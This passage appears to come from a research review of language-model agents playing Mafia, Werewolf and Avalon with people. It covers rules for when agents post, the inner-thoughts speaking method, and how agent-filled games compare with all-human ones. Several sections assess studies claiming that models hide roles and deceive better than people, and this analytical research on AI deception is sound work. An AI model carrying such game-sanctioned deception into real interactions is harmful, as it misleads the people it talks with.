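The agents wrote almost 70 times as many words as people did. Each day lasted two and a half minutes, so if nearly all the messages came in the daytime, the agents wrote about 3,700 words a minute, more than any human player could have read.

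The scheduler accounts for the smaller part of this excess. The agents posted 3.7 times as many messages as people, but each message was more than 18 times as long, and length depends on the generator. Kao, Vats and Davis mention neither a length limit nor a typing delay, and the LLMafia agent had both. At one second per word, a 110-word message would take nearly two minutes to appear, so an agent could post only one per day. These agents each posted about 11 messages per day, while people posted about three.

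Ten agents playing together may also prompt each other to post more, since every message gives the other nine something to answer. GPT-4o might be much quieter among six people who post a few words at a time. The 1/n rule would not have solved this problem, because the average share of ten agents is always one in ten, whether they post 30 messages or 3,000. In LLMafia, the rule produced roughly human message totals because people set the pace.

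The GPT-4o games therefore suggest that a model won't send messages at a human pace without intervention, but they don't show that the nudge is the best fix. A length limit and a typing delay might help more. Researchers could test this by removing only the nudge from the LLMafia agent and having it play with people again.

### Thinking before deciding to speak

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, took a different approach after finding that language models are poor at predicting who will speak next in a group chat. They showed GPT models the last five messages and asked who would speak next. GPT-4o was right 70% of the time when the latest message addressed a particular person, but only 12% of the time when it was open to everyone, no better than random guessing (13%). About 95% of the messages in the collection were open to everyone.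 Training GPT-3.5 on these chats raised its score for open messages only to 16%.

Liu and colleagues argue that who speaks next depends in large part on what each person privately wants to say, as well as on the conversation itself. Their agent continually generates private thoughts and speaks when it has a strong enough reason to voice one. In friendly group chats, people preferred it 82% of the time to an agent that relied on predicting the next speaker.

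Tanaka and colleagues later adapted this method to Werewolf, where a player may have good reason to keep a thought private. Their agent works as follows:

1. A new message, or ten seconds of silence, starts the process.
2. The agent retrieves the three most relevant items from its memory, which holds strategy notes and its own earlier thoughts.
3. The model forms one quick reaction and three more considered thoughts. Each considered thought is a plan for a message, such as asking a player to justify an accusation.
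4. The model scores each thought from 1 to 5 for how strongly the agent would want to voice it now. It weighs relevance and timing, how useful the thought would be to the agent's side, and the risk of giving something away.
5. The model judges whether the conversation calls on the agent, on another player or on nobody in particular. The program then decides whether to speak, and the model turns the chosen thought into a short message.

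To rank its memories, the agent first has the model restate the latest message u as a clearer sentence u′. The relevance of a memory x is

max(sim(x, u), sim(x, u′)) × w × λ^(t − τ)

where sim measures similarity in meaning, w is a weight that the researchers set by hand, t is the current time and τ is when the agent stored the memory. The factor λ makes older memories fade. For an earlier thought, the agent compares u with the message that prompted the thought, not with the thought itself. When a similar accusation comes up again, the agent can thus recall what it thought the first time and stay consistent.

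If r is the highest score among the three considered thoughts, the rule for speaking is:

- when the conversation calls on the agent, it always speaks
- when the conversation calls on nobody in particular, it speaks if r is at least 4.0
- when the conversation calls on someone else, it speaks only if r is at least 4.3

If no considered thought scores high enough, the agent may still voice its quick reaction, with a probability that depends on the situation.

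Unlike the scheduler in LLMafia, this agent works out roughly what it would say before deciding whether to say it. It also treats a direct question differently from general chat, which the 1/n rule does not. However, this agent's rule is sensitive to small changes in scoring. In a published example, most scores lie between 3.8 and 4.4, so a model that scored slightly more generously would talk much more. Tanaka and colleagues chose the two thresholds by trial and error, and another model would probably need new ones.

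Fixed rules also determine when some of the most important messages are sent. The seer reports each night's result at the start of the day without going through the five steps, and every agent saves its last message of the day to announce its vote. The contest limits each agent to four messages a day, so an agent uses its private thoughts to time at most three of them, or two if it is the seer.

### Ten people watch the inner-thoughts agent

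Tanaka and colleagues tested the method in Japanese, in five-player games with a werewolf, a possessed player, a seer and two villagers. Copies of the same agent filled all five seats. For comparison, the team built a simpler agent without private thoughts. It spoke when another player called on it, stayed silent when another player called on someone else, and otherwise spoke with a probability of 30%.

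The ten raters watched three games with each agent, replayed with the original timing. They then rated the dialogue from 1 to 7 on six dimensions.

| Dimension | Inner thoughts | Simpler agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to human conversation | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Coherence | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Engagement | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Timing of messages and silences | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Initiative | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Adaptability | 4.3 | 4.0 |

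The inner-thoughts agent had a higher average score on every dimension, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When asked which set of games felt more natural and human-like, four people chose the simpler agent, three chose the inner-thoughts agent and three saw no difference. With only ten raters, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Even so, the inner-thoughts agent's average timing score was just below the midpoint of the scale.

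The raters' most common complaint about the inner-thoughts agent was that players ignored questions. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the agent's slowness, because it makes five model calls each time it considers speaking, compared with two for the simpler agent. The delay would matter more in a busier chat. In LLMafia, the other players at a full table wrote about 28 messages in a two-minute day. If each message started the process, the agent would make about 140 calls in that time.

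In one published game, three players were left, and the werewolf, George, had begun preparing a message after a silence. Just before it appeared, another player, Shion, asked George to explain its position and say whom it would vote for. George's message arrived 0.2 seconds later, but it asked the third player, Mio, to justify her own view. Mio then questioned George directly. George replied that the evidence against it was weak, but still did not name a voting target. The rule made George speak when Mio called on it, but nothing required the highest-scoring thought to answer every question.

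Raters criticised the simpler agent for long silences, which its 30% rule helps to explain. If each of the other four players independently has a 30% chance of speaking after an open message, all four stay silent 24% of the time. With three players left, the other two both stay silent 49% of the time. A higher probability might have prevented much of this silence without adding private thoughts.

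The researchers also kept only games that finished within eight minutes. This made the replays similar in length, but may have excluded the games with the worst silences.

Several raters said that players in the inner-thoughts games gave better reasons for their claims. The method changes both what the agent says and when it says it, so the higher ratings may be due more to content than to timing. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

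### Three designs that Eckhaus and colleagues did not test

Eckhaus and colleagues suggest having the generator write a message before the scheduler decides whether to send it. The inner-thoughts agent works similarly, but it judges a plan before writing the final text. A scheduler given the full message could also reject it for being too long or repeating an earlier remark, which would have helped the smaller model in LLMafia. Tanaka and colleagues make a similar objection to turn-based methods in which agents bid for the next turn, because the agents set their bids without a particular message in mind.

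The drawback is that the generator would write many drafts that the agent never posts. If the program checked once a second, the generator would write up to 120 drafts in a two-minute day, and the agent would post about four. Writing a draft only when someone posts or the chat goes quiet, as the inner-thoughts agent does with its plans, would reduce the number of unused drafts.

Another proposal is to train the model to output a special "pass" token whenever it has nothing to say, so that a single call produces either a message or a decision to stay silent. Chat logs could supply the training examples, with a pass at every moment when a player did not post. But if the program calls the model once a second, a model that always passes would match about 97% of the choices of a player who posts four times in two minutes. Training would therefore have to give extra weight to the rare moments when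 people post.

Silence in a chat log is also ambiguous, because the player may be typing, thinking or deliberately keeping quiet. Tanaka and colleagues cite several recent projects that train or evaluate models on whether to speak or stay silent, but most of them assume that the participants are cooperating. Silence among cooperating participants usually means that someone has nothing useful to add, while a silent Mafia player may be hiding something.

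The simplest proposal is to prompt the agent to speak after every n new messages, where n is the number of active players. In a seven-player game, the other six players would write about 25 messages in a day at the LLMafia average. If only their messages count towards n, the agent would post three or four times, close to the human average, without having to decide when to speak.

But such an agent would never break a silence and could not respond quickly to an accusation. If someone accused it just after it posted, it would have to wait about seven messages, or roughly half a minute at that pace, before replying. Deep Wolf's rule had the same weakness.

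### Delay at a spoken table

When players speak aloud, everyone hears an agent's computing delay of a few seconds, which can pass for typing in a text chat. In *Verbal Werewolf*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten this delay in a system that lets people play with agents that speak in the synthetic voices of eight celebrities.

Fan and colleagues chose DeepSeek V3 to write the speeches, partly because the related reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, takes longer to respond. A speech program turns each half-sentence into audio as soon as the model has written it, so an agent starts talking before its speech is fully written. They noticed a slight delay, mainly in the opening sentences of the first speaker in a discussion. After that, the audio generally took longer to play than to produce, so the system had time to prepare what came next.

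Fan and colleagues claim that the system significantly improves user engagement compared with text-only games, but they report no user study and no measured delays. Their test also avoids the hardest part of live conversation, because players speak in a fixed, repeating order that determines whose speech the program should prepare next. When a person speaks, though, the next agent cannot prepare a proper reply until it has received that person's words, so the opening delay may return after every human turn.

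In an open discussion, an agent would also have to recognise when someone had finished speaking. Liu and colleagues point out that people's pauses within a turn are typically longer than the gaps between speakers, so an agent that starts talking at the first short silence will often interrupt. If it waits to be sure, somebody else may start first.

A fast spoken agent also has less time to judge its own words. Speaking half a sentence at a time saves time because the agent starts talking before the speech is complete, so it can't check the whole message first. The inner-thoughts method would be slower still. If its five calls took one second each and ran one after another, the agent would join the discussion five seconds late. It could keep a few thoughts ready, but they might no longer fit when an opening came.

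### What a fair comparison would need

These studies do not show which timing method is best, because the agents also differed in other ways. The GPT-4o agents and the LLMafia agent had different models, message lengths and fellow players. A fair comparison would give every agent the same model, persona, length limit and typing delay, and change only the rule for when to post. The agents should also form their messages in the same way, so if the inner-thoughts agent plans its messages, an agent that speaks after every n messages should plan them too.

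In a comparison of timing rules, the agents should post equally often on average. Otherwise, one rule may do better only because its agent talks less. One version should post at random moments as a baseline. Researchers would also have to decide whether to give every agent the same total delay, including computing time, which would test the quality of its decisions, or to let each run at its own speed, which would test how well the method works in practice.

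The same people should play with every version, in random order and at tables of the same size, without knowing which version they face. Players could get better at spotting agents with practice, so a fixed order could favour whichever version came first.

Win rates would be a poor way to choose between these timing rules. Researchers would need almost 400 games with each rule, all with the agent in the same role, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%, while LLMafia has 33 games in total.

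Villagers' votes against the agent would be more informative, and an agent with a better timing rule should receive fewer of them than one that posts at random. Researchers could also record how often the agent answers direct questions, how quickly it responds to accusations, and how many messages arrive between its decision to post and the post itself. They could supplement these measures with players' ratings of the agent's timing and their guesses about which player was the AI.

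## Whether an agent changes the game compared with all-human play

To measure an agent's effect on a group of people, researchers need to compare games that include the agent with all-human games, rather than only comparing agents with one another. Both kinds of game need the same rules and pool of players, and each table must be randomly assigned either an agent or a person for one seat. A systematic difference between the two kinds of game would then be the agent's effect.

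An agent might change how often the village side wins, whom people vote against or how much they talk. Comparisons of votes and talk should exclude the agent and, in all-human games, the person in the corresponding seat. Otherwise an agent that writes long messages would make the group seem more talkative even if the other players behaved the same.

### Two effects in one dataset

Eckhaus and colleagues put an agent in every LLMafia game and told every player that one of them was an AI. The agent's messages and people's search for an AI could therefore each have changed the games. In the games with the larger model, most players named a person as the AI. If anyone voted based on such a suspicion, the announcement changed the game independently of anything the agent did.

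Experiments with simpler games suggest that a label alone can change how people play. In *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), 1,395 participants competed in pairs. They escalated against an opponent labelled human but held back against one labelled an optimising machine. The sessions in which participants knew for certain that they faced a human all ran first, so timing could explain some of the difference.

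Schneier, in *Human Trust of AI Agents*, quotes the abstract of a laboratory experiment in which the same people played against humans and against language models. Each player chose a number, aiming to come closest to a fixed fraction of the average. People chose lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose zero, the best choice if all players reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same. Neither experiment involved hidden roles or group discussion, so we can't tell from them which way Mafia players' behavior would change.

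To separate the agent's effect from the effect of players looking for an AI, researchers would need to run games with and without an agent, each with and without an announcement to players about AI. They could measure the agent's effect by comparing games with and without it in which players were told the same thing. Comparing agent-free games with and without the announcement would show the effect of looking for an AI. LLMafia covers only one of these four kinds of game. Researchers could make the announcement without lying by telling everyone that some tables include an AI and others don't.

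The later games by Xu and colleagues come closest to this design. The same teams played with and without an agent, in random order and after the same announcement about AI. However, players spoke in fixed turns, and a team that had just played with an agent might still have been looking for one in the next game. Shibata and colleagues also had all-human games to compare with, but had collected them earlier to train Deep Wolf.

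Researchers have varied the number of agents more systematically outside hidden-role games. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) randomly assigned 127 people to eight conditions. Five of these differed in their share of agents (0%, 12.5%, 33.3%, 50% and 75%) and had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people respectively, which implies 24 seats per condition. A group size must be divisible by both 8 and 3 to allow exactly 12.5% agents in one condition and a third in another, so if all groups were the same size, each condition had just one group of 24. One stubborn person could then have influenced the result for a whole condition. A Mafia version would need many tables for each share of agents, because the players at a table all affect one another.

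### Mafia games among people only

An existing collection of all-human games might stand in for the missing baseline without the need to run new ones. For *Putting the Con in Context* (2022), Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero recruited 460 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed 44 games. As in LLMafia, players chatted freely by text under invented names, and there were no special roles. The published sample messages date from November 2018, when players had little reason to suspect that one of them was a chatbot.

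The table compares these games with LLMafia. Figures marked with an asterisk come from the 28 games that Kao, Vats and Davis later selected from the collection.

| | Human games | LLMafia |
|---|---|---|
| Players per game | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Length in days | 3.1* | between 2 and 3 |
| Messages per person per game | 5.1 | about 8 |
| Words per message, people only | 5.9* | 4.0 |
| Mafia win when they | reach parity | outnumber the bystanders |

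Games with an agent were shorter, but table size alone could explain the difference. With two mafia members and random voting, a game lasts about 2.5 days on average with seven players and about 3.5 days with nine or ten. People sent more messages in games with an agent but wrote about as many words, roughly 30 to 35 per game in both sets.

Even these rough figures depend on how researchers count messages. Ibraheem and colleagues report an average of 49 messages per game, while Kao, Vats and Davis report 73 for their 28 games. Leaving out 16 quiet games can't fully explain the difference. Those games would have had to average about eight messages each, which would make the standard deviation across all 44 games at least 31, well above the 24 that Ibraheem and colleagues report. The two teams must have counted different things, and the higher figure may include announcements or the mafia's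 private chat.

The players also had different reasons to take part. Ibraheem and colleagues paid $2.50 for completing the task, plus a bonus for time spent waiting for others to arrive, and mention no reward for winning. Of their 421 players, 72 never posted a message, including 69 bystanders, or about one bystander in five. People in LLMafia played more than two games each on average, which suggests that many of them enjoyed it. If they talked more, the cause could be the agent, the task of identifying the AI, practice, smaller groups or simply more interest in the game.

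The collection is more useful for checking whether an agent's behavior would be unusual for a person. Ibraheem and colleagues describe mafia members who pretended to be undecided, cast suspicion on players they knew to be innocent, or invented a motive for someone else. One wrote, "It's a little early to tell." Jackie's message in LLMafia about still figuring out its thoughts is very similar, so it shouldn't by itself be taken as a sign that a player is a machine.

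The human mafia members also posted about nine messages each, compared with about four for bystanders, though the mafia count may include private messages at night. If mafia members also posted more during the day, the most talkative LLMafia players may have been voted out so often because more of them were mafia.

### Whether models hide better than people

Ibraheem and colleagues used their games to train programs that guess a player's role from the chat. One program, built on the early language model GPT-2, estimated how likely a player's messages would be if the player were mafia and if the player were a bystander. The programs tended to rate mafia members as more suspicious than bystanders, but could not reliably identify them.

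In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis used the same kind of detection to compare models with people. They gave GPT-4-Turbo the daytime transcript of each game, without the roles of players who had been voted out, and asked it to name the two mafia members. They used transcripts from their 35 games among GPT-4o agents and from 28 of the human games. They left out the other 16 human games because people had not voted or had run into technical problems.

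The detector read each game up to the end of day 1, then again up to the end of day 2, and so on. The table shows how often it correctly named at least one mafia member, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Transcript up to | Games among models | Games among people |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
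| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All transcripts | 52.27% | 58.62% |
| Random guessing | 37.77% | 40.29% |

Kao, Vats and Davis treat a low detector score as a sign of good deception, and conclude that models deceive better than people in this setting. The detector scored 52.27% on games among models and 58.62% on games among people, a gap of about 6.4 percentage points. However, random guessing would also score 2.5 points lower on the games among models, because they had slightly more players, which leaves a difference of about 4 points.

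This difference could easily be due to chance. The 198 transcripts come from 63 games, and each later transcript contains the earlier ones from the same game. If we count each game once, the standard error is about 13 points, so even the full gap is only half a standard error. The gap is widest in the day 1 row, where every game appears exactly once, but even there it is 15 points, or about 1.2 standard errors.

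The researchers also say that the result holds on every day, but on day 4 the detector did better on the games among models, even when they counted only the cases in which it named both mafia members. This reversal is weak evidence too, because one more correct answer would have raised the detector's day 4 score on human games from 63% to 75%.

The detector may also have found the mafia more easily in the human games by ruling out silent players. In the full collection, about eight players posted in an average game, and nearly all the mafia were among them. Someone who named two of those eight at random would find at least one of two mafia members 46% of the time, which would account for about a third of the detector's advantage over chance in the human games. The true share is probably smaller, since many of the silent players may have been in the 16 games that the researchers left out.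 But if silence did help the detector, human mafia members were easier to find because some bystanders had lost interest, which has little to do with how well anyone lied.

The games among models had the opposite problem, since their transcripts were almost 70 times as long. Kao, Vats and Davis argue that this did not overwhelm the detector, because its accuracy rose as it received more days of text. But accuracy can also rise because the transcripts show who died at night, and those players cannot be mafia. With ten players at the start, ruling them out raises the success rate of random guessing to 42% on day 2 and 46% on day 3.

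By day 4 the rules reveal even more. If both mafia members were among the last four players, the game would already have ended at parity. So exactly one of the three players voted out by then must have been mafia, and anyone who names two of those three will be right two times in three. A detector that used this inference could reach 67% on day 4 without understanding any of the conversation. The rising scores therefore do not show that the detector tested handled the long transcripts well.

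Even a larger and clearer gap would be weak evidence about how an agent plays with people. In the games among models, a mafia agent hid among copies of itself rather than among people, as in LLMafia. The detector was also a model, from the same company as the agents, and no people read the transcripts for comparison. Its published reasoning used votes and night kills as well as messages, so its accuracy does not measure deceptive language alone.

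*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compared language models with rule-based programs and human games in Secret Hitler, a related hidden-role game. It found that the models' strategic depth lagged behind their conversational ability. An agent might therefore write a convincing denial and still give itself away through its decisions.

### A person in an agent's seat

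He and colleagues did the reverse and put one person among seven agents, so their games test how a human changes a group of models. They compared the results with 20 games from each of two line-ups of agents. The intervals below are exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of wins.

| Winning side | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village, one person on the village side | 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
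| Village, agents only | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| Werewolves, one person as a werewolf | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| Werewolves, agents only | 9 of 20 | 45% | 23% to 68% |

The person's side won less often than the matching agents in the village games and more often in the werewolf games. If people and agents were equally good, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time for the village side and 12% for the werewolves. The results are compatible with a person changing the win rate by anything from a drop of about 50 percentage points to a rise of about 8 in the village games, and from a drop of about 2 points to a rise of almost 60 in the werewolf games.

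He et al. call the results "directionally consistent" with the games among agents, and the order does match. The village side won 7 games with a person on its side and 2 with a person among the werewolves. In the agent-only games, it did better with the first line-up (90%) than with the second (55%). But the two line-ups assigned the roles to different models. If the seven remaining agents kept their roles when a person joined, they could have produced this order regardless of what the person did.

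The choice of comparison also matters. He and colleagues compared the 70% win rate for human village players with the 90% won by one of the two best agent line-ups on the village side, which makes it look like a decline. Compared with the 55% won by either of the two worst, it would look like an improvement. The werewolf result stands out more, since no line-up of agents won more than 45% of its games as werewolves.

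The study's main theory fits only half of these results. He and colleagues used a questionnaire to score models and people from 0 (compliant) to 100 (persuasive). They argue that compliance helps honest players cooperate and werewolves stay hidden. The people were more compliant than the models, so the theory would predict that a person helps either side. With a person on their side, the werewolves did win more often, but the villagers won less often.

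The researchers also measured how long the agents survived. When a person played on the village side, average survival for each of six model families was within 0.05 rounds of its average in matching games without people. This is their best evidence that a person made little difference. When a person played as a werewolf, all six averages fell, by between 0.05 and 1.25 rounds. Alibaba's model had the largest drop, from an average of 3.25 rounds without a person. Faster werewolf wins could explain these drops, but it is hard to see them as further evidence that a person made little difference.

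The people were also not a random sample. Twenty took the questionnaire, and He and colleagues kept the 12 who finished it in roughly 12 to 23 minutes and scored at least 35. The score cutoff excluded the most compliant people, even though the study was about compliance. With 20 games among 12 people, some must have played more than once, so the ten games in each role may not be ten independent results.

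### Avalon teams with and without agents

Two studies of Avalon come closer to the original question. In Avalon, a few Evil players, who know one another, hide among a larger Good team. Players propose a small party for each quest and vote on whether to approve it. The party's members then secretly choose success or failure, and the quest fails if any member chooses failure. The Good team wins after three successful quests and the Evil team after three failures. No one is eliminated during the game.

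*Secret Robot*, a Princeton senior thesis of April 2026, includes an all-human comparison, which most Mafia studies lack. People played Avalon through a website in three randomly assigned conditions that differed in how many of the Evil players were AI agents. Evil teams with agents did much worse than all-human Evil teams, and teams of one person and one agent did worst. The abstract describes the shortfall as gross but gives no win rates or number of games, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

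The mixed team came last, which is surprising because the all-agent team should have done worst if agents were just worse liars than people. The person and the agent may have coordinated badly, since an Evil player has to guess what a partner will do on a quest, and this may be harder when the partner reasons differently. The contrast between them might also have made one of the two easier to notice, or the gap between the mixed team and the all-agent team might be luck.

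This matters for LLMafia because a mafia agent there always had at least one human partner. The agent's win rate showed no sign of such a handicap, but it played too few games as mafia to rule out a large one. Mafia partners can talk privately every night, while Evil players in standard Avalon have to coordinate in front of everyone. Poor coordination might therefore be a smaller problem in Mafia, even if it caused the result in *Secret Robot*.

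*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) puts agents on the Good team instead. Its agent, GRAIL, leaves most of the reasoning about roles to a separate program, which estimates how likely each player is to be Evil from the parties, votes and quest results so far. The language model reads the chat and judges only whether suspicion of a player should rise, fall or stay the same. It also writes the agent's messages. GRAIL approves a party only if every member is more likely to be Good than Evil.

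In each test game, two people on the Evil team played against one person and three agents on the Good team. Fifteen groups of three people each played one game with GRAIL and one with agents based on OpenAI's o4-mini, in random order. The Good team won 10 games (67%) with GRAIL and 4 (27%) with o4-mini. The exact confidence intervals are 38% to 88% and 8% to 55%, and the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

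Rahimirad and colleagues describe GRAIL as the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. Their experiment shows that GRAIL was probably a better teammate than o4-mini, but it doesn't show whether GRAIL was better than a human teammate, because no games had four people on the Good team. Good teams with GRAIL won 67% of their games, which would be worse than an all-human team if that team would have won 80%, but much better if it would have won 40%.

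Unlike in LLMafia, the researchers in the GRAIL study did not tell participants that any players were AI. But they acknowledge that GRAIL's messages were repetitive when several copies played together, which made the agents easy to detect. Some participants may therefore have started looking for machines anyway.

GRAIL distinguished Good players from Evil ones whether its opponents were people or agents, but it never became as confident about people as it did about agents. Rahimirad and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people were better at deceiving it. Kao, Vats and Davis, who also used a program as the judge, concluded that models deceive better than people in Mafia. Neither result settles the question. Rahimirad and colleagues caution that differences between the prompts for Good and Evil agents make direct comparison difficult, and GRAIL estimates roles mostly from party votes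 and quest results, which Mafia transcripts do not contain.

A further test without people suggests that a single agent may have only a small effect. The researchers filled the Good team with four copies of a weaker agent, ReCon, and replaced them with GRAIL one at a time. The team won 20% of 40 games with no copies of GRAIL, 23% with one, 43% with two, 65% with three and 68% with four. If human teams respond similarly, an experiment with one agent per table could easily miss a difference that would be obvious with three, and results from tables with three agents would be weak evidence about LLMafia.

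These results are hard to apply to Mafia, mainly because Avalon players can also reason from quest results. A failed quest proves that someone in the party is Evil. When Rahimirad and colleagues stopped GRAIL from using the chat to judge roles, it still won 75% of its games against other agents, even with a small language model. A Mafia bystander without special powers has only messages, votes and the choice of night victims to reason from. An agent in Mafia therefore depends much more on reading what people write, and its effect on the group depends more on whether they believe its messages.
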